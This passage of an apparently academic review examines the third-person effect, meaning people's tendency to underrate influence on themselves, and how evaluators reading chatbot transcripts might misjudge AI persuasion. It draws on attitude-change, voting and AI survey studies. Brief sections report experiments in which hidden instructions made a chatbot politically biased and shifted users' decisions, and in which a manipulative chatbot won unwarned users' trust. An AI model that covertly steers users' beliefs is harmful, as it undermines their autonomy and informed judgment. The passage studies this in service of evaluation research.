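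A reader who judges in this way would trust the visible features of a transcript over the participant's own account. If the chatbot used flattery or one-sided evidence and the participant came to agree with it, the reader would probably conclude that the tactics had worked. The reader would give little weight to the participant's remark that they had thought it over and found the argument convincing. The reader would probably also see more influence when the participant ends up with a belief the reader rejects, so two readers with opposite views on immigration might give different estimates for the same conversation about it.

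Pronin describes evidence that people treat their past selves somewhat like other people, partly because they no longer have direct access to what they were thinking then. If the explanation above is right, participants who reread their own conversation a year later might judge it more as an outsider would and report more influence than they did at the time.

### Assuming that messages work

People may also have different theories of how influence works on themselves and on others. When they judge others, they apply the rule that more exposure means more effect. *Behind the third-person effect*, by McLeod, Detenber and Eveland, compares this rule to the "magic bullet" model of the media, in which a message acts directly on a passive audience. When people judge themselves, they may also allow for their own efforts to resist.

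The three researchers connect this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. Someone who makes this error may think other people lack the strength of mind to resist a message, while knowing plenty of reasons why it would not work on themselves.

The finding about music lyrics in *Rethinking the social distance corollary* (Eveland, Nathanson and colleagues, 1999) fits this rule. But it is a correlation, and people who already believe that violent lyrics corrupt teenagers may therefore assume that teenagers listen to them constantly.

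Experiments with news stories provide stronger evidence, and McLeod and colleagues review several. In one, a newspaper with an editorial agenda did not change its readers' opinions, but those readers still thought that opinion in their community had changed. In others, researchers varied an article's slant, and participants' estimates of public opinion shifted with it, though in one case only when participants believed the article would reach many people. Another experiment varied whether the article said which side most people supported. The article's slant affected participants' estimates, but this information had no overall effect. Participants seem to have paid more attention to how the article might influence people than to what it said people thought.

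People sometimes take into account evidence of how others respond to a message. For example, readers' comments below a news story can shrink the gap between how much people think the story influences others and how much they think it influences them. A participant's objections in a conversation might do the same.

Without such a correction, someone who applies the exposure rule to transcripts would expect a long conversation full of persuasive messages to influence the participant more than a short one, even if the participant argued back throughout. Survey respondents have to guess whether other people saw a message, but someone reading a transcript can see that the participant received every one.

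### Memorable examples

Schmierbach and Boyle (2020), in *Concrete Examples of Abstract Others*, propose that people judge a message's influence on others partly by how easily they can think of someone it has influenced. They ran one study on media stereotypes and another on three kinds of advert chosen to produce different gaps between perceived influence on others and on oneself. In both, the ability to think of examples was the most consistent predictor, even after they controlled for perceived exposure and similarity.

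Schmierbach suggests in *Another Point of View* that people may remember more cases of media influencing others because they explain their own behaviour differently. When someone else behaves badly after watching or playing something violent, people may assume that the violence affected a weak personality, and remember the incident as a case of media influence. When they behave the same way themselves, they can point to other causes, so they have no such case to remember.

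The evidence is again correlational. People who already think adverts manipulate the public will probably notice and remember more cases of it, so the belief could explain the examples they recall. A researcher could test this by showing cases of influence to some randomly chosen participants, then asking all participants for their estimates of influence.

When people read transcripts, this explanation mainly predicts differences between readers. Someone who has just read a news story about a chatbot leading its user into a delusion might see more influence in an ordinary conversation about mortgages, and so might a professional evaluator who spends every day on the worst conversations. Reading about people who resisted a chatbot should have the opposite effect, but those cases probably make the news less often.

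### Comparison with an average person

Respondents to a survey question about "others" have to imagine who these people are. McLeod and colleagues note Richard Perloff's suggestion that it is easier to picture the media affecting a "faceless" audience than oneself. If respondents imagine an average person who is more easily swayed than most real people, they will overestimate the influence on others even if they judge themselves correctly.

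*A Social Comparison Explanation for the Third-Person Perception* (Shen, Palmer and colleagues, 2015) describes how people might compare their own susceptibility with the average person's. When they think of what they have in common with the average person, the two estimates move closer together, and when they think of differences, the estimates move apart. People may also use one estimate as an anchor and adjust from it to reach the other. For instance, someone who rates their own susceptibility at 2 might add two points for the average person, whom they consider more gullible, and arrive at 4.

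People can believe others are more easily swayed without wanting to flatter themselves. *Not All Perceptual Gaps Were Created Equal* lists differences in what people know about themselves and others as another possible source of error. For example, people may remember ignoring many adverts but have no idea how many their neighbours ignored.

Shen, Palmer and colleagues tested their account with 511 people in the experiment that had participants list similarities or differences. They report only "some evidence" for both effects, and found that people tended to use their estimate for themselves as the anchor. The students also reported a smaller gap between themselves and their classmates than between themselves and the average American, which fits the account, although the two surveys had different participants.

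Other findings fit less well. *Rethinking the Target Corollary* (Meirick, 2005) found the usual pattern of social distance for cigarette adverts, but individual respondents' measured distance from a particular group was generally unrelated to how much they thought the adverts influenced it. If people estimated influence by comparing themselves with the group, those who felt more different from it should have expected more influence.

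Readers of a transcript would compare themselves with a real person, so they should perceive less influence on participants who seem like themselves and more on those who seem strange or naive. They might think the chemtrails participant was more easily led than someone who asked about pensions, even if the chatbot had changed both people's views by the same amount.

### Where the predictions differ

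An evaluator could test several of these explanations with one set of transcripts. Every reader would estimate how far the chatbot shifted each participant's views, but a random half would first estimate how far it would have shifted their own views. If people exaggerate the influence on others to look good by comparison, the readers who rate themselves first should give higher estimates for the participants. Anchoring also predicts a difference, because those readers would start from their own number. The bias blind spot and the exposure rule give no reason to expect a difference.

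Another experiment could change the chatbot's messages and keep the participant's replies the same. The bias blind spot and the exposure rule both predict that adding flattery or false urgency would raise readers' estimates of influence, even though nothing in the replies suggests that the participant reacted. Inferring influence from such cues could easily mislead an evaluator, because their frequency was a poor predictor of success in Akbulut and colleagues' study.

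The evaluator could tell those two explanations apart by giving the same transcripts to readers who agree with the chatbot's conclusion and readers who reject it. The bias blind spot predicts higher estimates from readers who reject the conclusion, since they would look for a bias to explain why the participant accepted it. The exposure rule predicts the same estimates from both groups, because the participant saw the same messages either way.

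Of the five explanations, the bias blind spot has the best support. It explains why people miss influence on themselves and why they readily see it in others, and the voting and conformity studies apply it to social influence. Self-enhancement probably also contributes, perhaps more than Pronin and colleagues thought. But a reader who judges only the participant is estimating influence on someone else, not on themselves. For that estimate, the exposure rule has the most direct evidence, because when researchers changed the slant of a news story, estimates of public opinion changed with it. The evidence for memorable examples is correlational, and the evidence for social comparison is mixed.

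These studies used news stories, adverts, ballot initiatives and a sham test, so they didn't test any of the five explanations in AI conversations. Applying the explanations to AI models as readers is an even bigger extrapolation. A model may have no self-image to protect, but it could have learned from human writing that persuasive techniques work on other people.

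## Who is mistaken: overrating others or underrating oneself

People may overrate a message's effect on others because they assume that messages work on other people, or they may miss its effect on themselves because of the bias blind spot. Either mistake produces a gap between their estimates for themselves and for others, so researchers also need to measure the message's actual influence to find out which mistake people make.

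Suppose people estimate that a conversation shifted their own views by 2 points and other people's by 8, a gap of 6. If the actual average shift, measured against a control group, was 8 points, they underrated the effect on themselves by 6. If it was 2, they overrated the effect on others by 6. If it was 5, they did both, by 3 points each.

As long as the people who give the estimates belong to the same group as the "others" they judge,

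*gap = (estimate for others − measured influence) + (measured influence − estimate for self)*

The first bracket is how far people overrate others, and the second is how far they underrate themselves. Either can be negative. If the measured shift were 10, people would have underrated others by 2 and themselves by 8, so the gap of 6 would be smaller than their error about themselves.

When the two groups differ, the formula needs a third term for the real difference between them. A panel of engineers who read teenagers' conversations with a chatbot might be right that it would have influenced the engineers less than it influenced the teenagers.

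Individuals within one group differ too. Lyons (2022), in *Why we should rethink the third-person effect*, used three surveys of 10,004 Americans in all to compare how susceptible people thought they were to false news with behavioural measures of their susceptibility. Of those who thought they were less susceptible than others, 62–68% were in fact less susceptible than average. If about half of all people are below average, guessing would have made about half of them right, so people seem to know a little about where they stand. But a whole group can't be less susceptible than its own average, so when its members' average estimate for themselves differs from their average estimate for the group, at least one of the two must be wrong.

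### The first tests disagreed

Cohen, Mutz and colleagues (1988), in *Perceived impact of defamation*, asked students to read defamatory newspaper articles. They had in mind libel juries, who have to judge how a publication affected other people, much as the reader of a transcript does. When the source was biased against the target, the students discounted the defamation themselves but expected it to influence others even more. Someone who reads a transcript knowing that the chatbot had a hidden aim might do the same, and forget that the participant could have been suspicious too.

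Cohen and colleagues also compared the students' estimates with measured attitude change, and the estimates for others were closer to it than the estimates for themselves. Albert Gunther, who had worked on that experiment, got the opposite result in 1991. He showed some participants a negative article about an American police chief and measured its effect by comparing their opinion of him with a control group's. People's estimates for themselves were closer to the measured effect. Gunther and Thorson found the same in 1992 with advertising.

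Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves*, argue that the scales used in these experiments make the results hard to interpret. Gunther's participants rated the police chief from −9 to +9, but they estimated the article's influence on a separate 19-point scale with "no change" in the middle. Two points on the second scale may not correspond to two points on the first.

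How people use the rating scale can change which of their estimates looks more accurate. Suppose they rate the influence as 1 point on themselves and 3 on others, and attitudes actually moved by 2.5 points. At face value, the estimate for others is closer. But if people use the influence scale sparingly, so that each point stands for 2 points of attitude change, their estimates are really 2 and 6, and the estimate for themselves is closer.

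The strength of the message could also matter. People usually estimate that a message has almost no influence on them, which is nearly right when the message has little effect. So the experiments might get different results even if all their participants judged the same way.

### Six ratings on one scale

Douglas and Sutton avoided this problem by asking people what they and others thought at different times, always on the same scale, and subtracting to find the change.

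In their first study, psychology students in New Zealand rated their agreement with six statements about gun control from 1 to 7, and guessed how their classmates would answer. A week later, 65 of them read an extract from a pro-gun website. They then rated their own attitude and their classmates' attitude, both now and before the reading. Higher numbers mean more pro-gun attitudes.

| | A week earlier | Before reading, as recalled | After reading |
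| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own attitude | 2.67 | 3.04 | 3.11 |
| Classmates' attitude, as estimated | 3.75 | 3.46 | 3.79 |

The students thought their own attitudes had moved by 0.07 points and their classmates' by 0.33. Their own attitudes had actually moved by 0.45. Because the students were one another's classmates, the correct figure for their classmates was also 0.45.

This study had no control group, so some of the 0.45 could be ordinary drift over the week. Answering the first questionnaire may also have made students think about guns, and "before reading the material" could mean a minute or a week earlier. In two further studies, Douglas and Sutton therefore randomly assigned people to read a message or nothing. The second study used 87 students and a text claiming that fossil fuels do not harm the environment. The third used 92 friends and relatives of students and a text arguing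 that fossil fuels cause damaging climate change.

Douglas and Sutton (2008), in *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories*, used the same design with 96 students in Britain. Half read eight points suggesting that Princess Diana's death was no accident, including a claim that witnesses had heard a bang before the crash. All the students rated five theories, including that there was a secret service plot and that Diana had faked her death.

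The last two columns below split each gap using the formula above.

| Message | Measured change | Estimate for self | Estimate for others | Overrating of others | Underrating of self |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against gun control | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| In favour of fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Against fossil fuels | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
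| Diana conspiracy theories | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.71 | −0.22 | 0.78 |

In all four studies, people underrated their own change by more than they misjudged other people's. The unweighted averages across the studies are 0.62 for measured change, 0.57 for people's estimates of others' change and 0.19 for their estimates of their own.

Douglas and Sutton used the message against fossil fuels to test the effect of desirability. They expected people to exaggerate how much it had changed their views, since being persuaded by it would look good. Participants admitted some change, but they still underrated it and thought others had changed more. Perhaps they believed they had held the right view all along. Their ratings also had little room to change, since the average after reading was 6.20 out of 7. Douglas and Sutton did not check whether participants thought the message was desirable.

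### What the mistake about oneself consists of

In these studies, the estimate for oneself is the current attitude minus the recalled one. The measured change is the current attitude minus the actual earlier one, which in the later studies comes from the control group. The current attitude cancels out:

*underrating of self = recalled earlier attitude − actual earlier attitude*

People knew their current opinions, so their only mistake was to remember their old opinions as closer to the current ones than they really were. The students who read about Diana rated their earlier agreement with the conspiracy theories at 2.53 on average, while students who had read nothing averaged 1.75.

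The same algebra shows that two of the four results are weaker than Douglas and Sutton's main tests suggest. In the study of the pro-fossil-fuel text, they report strong evidence that people underrated their own change by 0.33 points. But when they compare recalled attitudes directly with the control group's, the same 0.33-point difference is not statistically significant, even on a lenient one-sided test. In the study of the opposite text, the direct comparison shows no reliable difference. The main tests seem to treat the control group's average as exact, although it comes from a few dozen people and could easily be off by one or two tenths of a point. The gun control and Diana results remain clearly significant in the direct comparison.

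Douglas and Sutton also asked the usual third-person questions and found the usual gap. In the gun control study, for example, students rated the article's influence at 2.77 out of 7 for themselves and 3.83 for their classmates. But people with a large gap on these questions did not generally have a large gap on the attitude scales. The correlation was −.06 in the first study, .40 in the second and .05 in the third. Noise could be responsible, since the attitude-scale gap is calculated from four ratings and will be even less reliable than the usual gap, which is calculated from two. The question "how much did this influence you?" could also make people think about something other than how far their opinion moved, such as whether they found the article convincing.

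### Whether people were really right about others

Douglas and Sutton conclude that people judged others' attitude change accurately, because the estimates did not differ significantly from the measured change. But a small study can easily miss a difference. A rough calculation from the published figures for the Diana study suggests that students could have underrated their classmates' change by as much as 0.7 points or overrated it by as much as 0.2. The conclusion is more believable because the errors across the four studies were fairly small and went in both directions.

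People accurately judged how much others' attitudes changed, but not what those attitudes were to begin with. Before anyone had read the gun article, students guessed that their classmates' average attitude was 3.75. It was actually 2.67, an error more than twice as large as the article's effect. Someone reading transcripts might similarly have a fairly good idea of how much a conversation changed people's views but a poor idea of what those views were beforehand.

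A bigger problem is that all four messages worked. People who assumed that any persuasive text moves others by about half a point would look accurate in these studies, where the texts moved people by between 0.45 and 0.93 points, even if they had no insight into persuasion. They would be badly wrong about a text that moved nobody. The readers of the newspaper with an editorial agenda seem to have made this mistake about their community. Researchers can't rule out this explanation without showing people both messages that work and messages that fail.

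### Predictions about what people will do

Research on behaviour gives a similar picture. In *Feeling "holier than thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students to predict their own good deeds and other people's, and then checked what happened. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, summarises the results:

| | Prediction for self | Prediction for peers | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
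| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating in a game where betrayal was possible | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The students were too optimistic about everyone, but much more so about themselves. In the daffodil example, their estimates were 40 percentage points too high for themselves and 13 points too high for their peers.

Predicting one's own generosity is different from noticing that an article changed one's mind. Emily Balcetis and Dunning came closer to the question of influence by studying whether people help a research assistant who has spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. People are less likely to help when others are present. Participants said they would be about 90% likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three. They predicted that other people's likelihood of helping would drop from 72% when alone to 50% in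 a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% of people helped when alone and 23% helped in a group.

Participants therefore estimated that the group had no influence on themselves and a 22-point influence on others, when the actual influence was 27 points. As in Douglas and Sutton's studies, they judged the size of the influence on others well but misjudged the starting point.

People don't always judge the size of an influence correctly. In another study that Dunning describes, people considered a service that monitors spending and gives savings tips. They thought it would hardly affect their own chance of keeping to a budget but would make others 17 percentage points more likely to keep to theirs. The real effect was about 11 points. The gap came from both mistakes, since people overrated the influence on others by about 6 points and underrated the influence on themselves by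 about 11.

Dunning also compares people's predictions of their own behavior with predictions made by strangers. In one of the voting studies, strangers who knew five facts about a person's view of the election predicted whether that person would vote about as well as the person did, with correlations of .48 and .51. This is encouraging for readers of transcripts, who often have more than five facts. But the strangers knew facts that bear directly on voting, such as how interested the person was in the election. A participant who asks a chatbot three short questions about pensions may reveal nothing comparable.

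Participants also know things that no reader can see. According to Dunning, people have better access than outsiders to their own doubts, anxieties and mixed feelings. Someone may type "good point" to a chatbot out of politeness while privately thinking the argument is rubbish, and the reader sees only the agreement.

Culture may matter too. Dunning reports a study of children at a summer school on Mallorca, who predicted how many sweets they and others would give away. Children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave about as many. Both groups were accurate about their peers. If the same pattern holds for noticing influence, studies of students in Britain and New Zealand may exaggerate how much people elsewhere underrate its effect on themselves.

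### Knowing whose mind changed

Someone can be right about a message's average effect without knowing which people it moved. *Politically knowledgeable ideologues believe they are less effective in political conversations* (Combs, 2026) examines this with data from two experiments in which Americans discussed politics with an anonymous partner through a messaging app. In one, Democrats and Republicans tried to persuade each other about immigration or gun control. In the other, pairs of Democrats tried to agree on who had the best chance of beating Donald Trump in 2020. Afterwards, participants said whether they thought they had influenced their partner, and Combs compared their answers with the partner's change of opinion.

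People's reports of how much they had influenced their partner had very little to do with whether the partner's opinion had moved towards theirs. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they had influenced their partner, whether or not it had moved. Combs measured opinion change in two ways in each of two experiments. Successful persuaders reported reliably more influence than unsuccessful ones in only one of the four comparisons, and that result was borderline (p = .044).

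People who knew more about politics thought they had been less influential, but their knowledge did not affect how influential they actually were. Perhaps they expected opinions to be harder to change. If experts have the same expectation when they read transcripts, a panel of political scientists might report less influence than a panel of ordinary readers without being any better at identifying whose opinions had changed.

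Combs's participants had advantages over a reader. They took part in the conversation, were trying to change the other person's mind, could ask questions, and had a stake in the answer. Some of the partners' changes must have been drift or noise, which nobody could have spotted, so people may be somewhat better at recognizing when someone's mind has changed than the data suggest. But the study gives no reason to expect that readers can pick out the individuals whose minds changed.

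### People who notice a chatbot's bias

The evidence that people miss influence on themselves is less direct for AI conversations. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans to talk to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while the rest got a neutral version. Participants did two tasks in random order. They discussed obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to dissolve), and they divided a city's budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

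The biased chatbots shifted people's answers in both tasks, often against their own party's position. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Participants sent the chatbot only about five messages on average.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the chatbot was biased. Of the participants who had talked to a biased one, 54% said it probably or definitely was. In both tasks, Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the chatbot influenced the participants who had noticed the bias and those who had missed it.

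Noticing bias may still give some protection despite this result. Only about 100 people noticed it, and Fisher and colleagues warn that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference. The study randomly assigned who got a biased chatbot, but it didn't control who noticed the bias. People who asked more probing questions might have drawn out more blatant bias and also heard more of the chatbot's arguments. Noticing could then make each argument less persuasive, but people who noticed could be swayed as much overall as those who didn't because they heard more arguments.

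The researchers also didn't ask participants how much they thought their views had changed, so the experiment does not show that people underrated the influence on themselves. It does suggest that an evaluator shouldn't assume that people who recognized the bias were unaffected by it.

In the same experiment, Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations, and found no significant difference in technique between the biased chatbots and the neutral one. All of them often appealed to values or to authority. The biased chatbots differed in what they emphasised, such as the safety of citizens or fairness to the vulnerable. A reader looking for manipulative techniques would have found about as many in the neutral conversations, and might have missed the difference in emphasis.

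### If underrating oneself is the main mistake

Douglas and Sutton provide the best evidence on attitude change because they put the estimates and the measurements on the same scale, and this evidence favours Cohen and colleagues' result over Gunther's. It comes from only four small studies of written messages, two of which are statistically shaky. Still, it suggests that underrating oneself is more likely to be the main source of the gap, at least for messages that do persuade people.

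If that holds for AI conversations, a reader who sees more influence than the participant reports may well be closer to the truth. An evaluator could not dismiss the reader's estimate as a third-person effect, because the effect would come mostly from people underestimating the influence on themselves. Douglas and Sutton similarly argue that people who want to censor a message may judge its effect on others realistically and be wrong mainly in thinking themselves immune.

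Correcting readers for the gap could then make their estimates worse. The students in the Diana study estimated a change of 0.71 for their classmates and 0.15 for themselves. If an evaluator treated the gap of 0.56 as exaggeration and subtracted it from the estimate for classmates, that estimate would go from 0.22 too low to 0.78 too low. Asking readers to check their first answer against how far they think the conversation would have moved them might also make their estimates worse.

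Participants' accounts of how far their opinions moved would deserve less weight, particularly if nobody recorded those opinions beforehand. A participant who says "I already thought that" may be sincere but wrong. If participants rated their opinions before the conversation, as in most of the AI experiments, the evaluator can compare the reader's estimate with the change in ratings instead of relying on memory.

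Readers could still be wrong in some cases. They are most likely to overrate a chatbot's influence when it argues skilfully but the participant's view doesn't change. A reader who assumes that persuasion works will then report influence that never happened, and the participant who says "it didn't change my mind" will be right.

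## Self–other gaps in what people say about AI

Most research on the third-person effect concerns news, adverts and political messages, and people might think differently about AI. For instance, they might see a chatbot as a tool they control rather than a message someone has aimed at them. Researchers have mostly studied this with surveys. In most of them, people expect AI to harm others more than themselves, and in one large survey, people expect it to benefit themselves more than others.

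### Harm and benefit

For *Support for deepfake regulation*, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) surveyed 1,361 people in Switzerland in September 2023 about deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings faked with AI. Respondents estimated how much deepfakes influence their own opinions and those of the Swiss population. The average was 3.53 for themselves and 4.70 for the population, a difference of d = 0.77. This is not far from the pooled figure of 0.86 for undesirable influence in older media.

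Nobody measured how much deepfakes had changed opinions in Switzerland, so the survey can't show which of the two estimates was further off. Respondents were in a poor position to judge, because someone fooled by a deepfake doesn't know they saw one.

*Exploring the Antecedents of Risk Perception toward Generative AI* (曾, 李 and 吳, 2025) analysed 974 responses to a 2024 national internet survey in Taiwan. Generation X, millennials and Generation Z all thought AI's risks affected other people more than themselves. Risk covers more than influence on opinions, and some of the perceived gap could be real. For example, a retired person may be right that other people are more at risk of losing a job to AI.

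At least one study points the other way. Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable*, collected 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that people recognised that it easily influences them too. People can admit this and still think others are more easily influenced, so the finding doesn't rule out a gap. But it suggests that people are not always confident they could resist AI.

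People answer differently when asked about benefits. In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 people across the United States about ChatGPT. Respondents tended to believe that they would benefit more than others from its positive influence, which is a first-person effect. They also thought they could use it more critically, ethically and efficiently than other people.

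So the direction of the gap seems to depend on whether the influence is good or bad, as it does for other media. However, benefiting from ChatGPT is different from being persuaded by it. Someone could expect it to save them hours of work each week and still deny that it could ever change their mind about immigration. The survey is therefore little evidence of whether people would readily admit that a chatbot had persuaded them of something true.

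### Reading a false message

Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, came closer to a real encounter with AI, because their participants read a message before judging its influence. They recruited people in Taiwan through university courses, social media adverts and community organisations, and 497 took part in the first experiment. Each read a false health message in the style of LINE, a messaging app very popular in Taiwan. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages, including details such as invented Harvard research and a claim to prevent 90% of cancers. The others were adapted from false messages that fact-checkers had found in circulation. Participants then rated the message's influence on themselves and on the general public.

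The gap was larger among people who rated themselves higher on AI literacy, critical thinking and confidence in their ability to check information. Because these are self-ratings, they may partly measure self-confidence. When the same participants judged whether an AI had written a message, they were right 53.2% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. They may still have been right to feel resistant, since a person can reject a claim about lemon water and cancer without knowing whether an AI wrote it.

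In Chung and colleagues' survey, the gap between how well people thought they and others could use ChatGPT depended on how much they thought they knew about it, not on how much they actually knew. But in the Taiwanese internet survey, higher AI literacy was associated with a smaller gap in Generation X and made no reliable difference in the other two generations. The three studies measured different gaps and different kinds of knowledge, so it's hard to say which is right. An evaluator therefore can't assume that readers chosen because they call themselves AI experts will see less of a difference between themselves and the participants.

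Chen and Chiu found a smaller gap among people who said that judging the message took a lot of mental effort. They suggest that a hard task makes even capable people realise they could be fooled too. The gap was larger among people who felt confused by a message and smaller among those who felt hopeful, while fear and anxiety made no reliable difference.

In a second experiment, with 378 people, Chen and Chiu tested three short lessons, on how AI works, checking facts, and recognising emotional tricks such as false urgency. All three shrank the gap, by 0.38 to 0.52 points on a 7-point scale. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the first experiment, because if difficulty makes people humble, the lesson on emotional tricks should have widened the gap by making the judgments feel much easier. Perhaps practising on examples taught participants that they make mistakes, regardless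 of how hard the judgments felt.

The experiment used only false messages, so participants who admitted being influenced were also admitting that they had believed something false. It also used single messages, which can't answer a reader's doubts as a chatbot can. Participants reported how much they were influenced, but the experiment did not establish how much the messages had changed their beliefs about health.

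### Using AI responsibly

People also judge their own use of AI more favorably than other people's. *Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder* (2024) reports nine studies with 4,498 participants, who rated their own contribution to work co-written with ChatGPT higher than they rated other people's contribution to similar work. Participants judged how much of the work came from the technology and how much from human effort, according to ResponseSource's *New Research Reveals How Blind We Are to the Influence of AI*, a press release about the research. They thought that they mostly used ChatGPT for inspiration, while others used it to hand over the work. They also considered their own use more acceptable.

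This is a kind of self–other gap in AI influence, because claiming most of the credit for a text implies that ChatGPT contributed little. The bias blind spot could explain it. People remember what they were thinking as they wrote, but they may picture someone else's use of ChatGPT as only a prompt and an answer. The same might happen with beliefs. Someone who forms an opinion while talking to a chatbot may remember the thinking as their own, while a reader of the transcript would see which arguments the chatbot supplied.

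Academics make a similar distinction. In *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), a survey of researchers' views on large language models, some respondents feared that colleagues would have models write their papers, but said they themselves used models only for editing. The paper compares this to the third-person effect. Some respondents may have been right about their colleagues, and others may have been reluctant to admit how they used the models.

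Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, studied tools that change how people come across to others, for example by rewriting their texts, altering their voices or improving their appearance on video calls. In the first of two studies, 477 people in Britain rated how likely they and others were to use such tools, averaging 2.80 out of 5 for themselves and 3.73 for others. In the second, 765 Americans answered on a scale from 0 to 100, but each was asked only about themselves or only about others. The gap was still large, at 40 for themselves and 71 for others. As in Price and Tewksbury's experiments with news, people didn't need to compare themselves with others for the gap to appear.

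Purcell and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how much others use these tools, because respondents predicted more use by others than by themselves. But people may predict their own behaviour badly, and the estimates for others may have been the better forecast. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, notes that the data date from 2021 and 2022, before many of today's tools became common.

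They also conclude that people expect others to use the tools less responsibly. They measured how closely expected use followed acceptability. Each additional point of acceptability went with 0.78 points more expected use when people judged themselves, but only 0.34 when they judged others. So people expected their own behaviour to follow their standards much more closely than other people's behaviour would. But this may be because other people have different standards. Someone who disapproves of altering their voice on a call may expect many others to do it because those others see nothing wrong with it.

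Americans in the second study found the tools slightly more acceptable for others than for themselves (57.6 against 52.9), while *Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder* found the opposite for ChatGPT. So people don't judge themselves more kindly on every question about AI. The kind of tool may explain the different results, since it is easy to describe one's own use of ChatGPT as looking for inspiration, and harder to find such a flattering description for using an AI that changes one's face.

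### Support for rules on AI

If Davison's behavioural hypothesis applies to AI, people who think others are especially vulnerable should want more restrictions. Rauchfleisch, Jungherr and Wuttke (2025), in *Explaining public preferences for regulating Artificial Intelligence in election campaigns*, tested this in 2024 surveys of 1,199 Americans and 1,200 people in Taiwan. They asked three questions about how political campaigns in general, rather than AI, affect the respondent, and the same three about voters in general. Both countries showed the usual gap. On a scale up to 7, Americans averaged 3.69 for themselves and 4.44 for other voters, and people in Taiwan averaged 4.25 and 4.83.

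The results on regulation differ a good deal between studies:

| Study | Country | Who was more likely to support rules on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vogler and colleagues | Switzerland | People who saw more influence on others (a weak link) |
| 曾 and colleagues | Taiwan | No reliable link with the gap |
| Chen and Chiu | Taiwan | People with a larger gap (support for labelling AI content) |
| Chung and colleagues | United States | People with a smaller gap in how well they and others use ChatGPT |
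| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | United States | People who saw more influence on others and less on themselves |
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | Taiwan | People who saw strong influence on both, most of all |

The American result from Rauchfleisch and colleagues is the closest to Davison's idea. Each additional point of perceived influence on others was associated with 0.31 points more support for regulating AI in campaigns, while each additional point of perceived influence on oneself was associated with 0.08 points less. A gap score would have hidden that the association was almost four times as strong for others as for oneself.

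In Taiwan, support was strongest among people who thought campaigns greatly influenced both themselves and others, which researchers call a second-person effect. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that Americans saw AI in campaigns as something the other party's supporters would misuse or fall for, while in Taiwan the debate was about disinformation from China, which could threaten everyone. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

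In the Swiss survey, perceived influence on others was only weakly linked to support for regulating deepfakes (a standardised coefficient of .07, where 1 would be a very strong link). Perceived risks to the media and the economy had stronger links, at .27 and .25. The .07 may understate the role of fear for others, because the analysis held those perceived risks constant. Someone who thinks deepfakes fool the public will probably also call them a risk to the media, and the coefficient for media risk would then include some of that person's worry about the public.

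Chung and colleagues' result runs against the hypothesis. People who thought they used ChatGPT much better than others were less supportive of government regulation but more supportive of teaching people how to use it. Perhaps they didn't want rules that would also restrict them. If evaluators of AI think the same way, a low opinion of users might lead them to recommend warnings or training more often than bans.

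The links in the table are all correlations, so something else, such as a general distrust of technology, could explain them. Chen and Chiu's second experiment provides slightly better evidence of causation, because it measured support for rules before and after lessons that shrank the gap. Support for teaching media literacy rose more than support for labelling AI content. But the lessons also taught people about AI and misinformation, so the smaller gap may not have caused any change in support.

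### Outreach that people only imagined

People may also object to AI persuasion for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, ran an experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them. They then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk, but they did not have the conversation. The description varied at random in whether they would talk to a human or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade them.

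Participants found the outreach less welcome when it aimed to persuade or used AI. On a 7-point scale, an aim to persuade raised the perceived threat to their freedom by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain, while the use of AI raised it by only 0.19 and 0.27. But AI lowered acceptability ratings about as much as persuasion did, by 0.58 and 0.55 points compared with 0.50 and 0.57. Participants seem to have objected to AI mainly because they thought a machine had no place in that conversation, and less because they feared it would pressure them.

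Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected persuasion to seem even worse when it came from an AI. They found no sign of this in the United States. In Britain, the combined effect of persuasion and AI was less negative than the sum of their separate effects on four of the six outcomes. AI did not reliably make people less willing to take part in either country.

The experiment included no questions about influence on other people, so it can't show a self–other gap. It is still relevant because a reader who knows that one side of a transcript is an AI may call the influence illegitimate without thinking it was large. If evaluators ask only whether the chatbot manipulated the participant, they can't tell this disapproval from an overestimate of influence.

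People who have talked to a chatbot may judge it much more favorably than people who have only imagined a conversation with one. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, participants who received no warning tended to trust a manipulative chatbot's intentions. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch told half their participants that the aim was persuasion, while Smith and colleagues hid the chatbot's aim. Still, it would be unwise to predict people's judgments of real conversations from their judgments of imagined ones.

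### After a real conversation

No study seems to have asked people, after a real conversation with an AI, both how far it changed their own view and how far it would change someone else's. Several recent experiments come close, but their questions are only about the participant, the chatbot or both.

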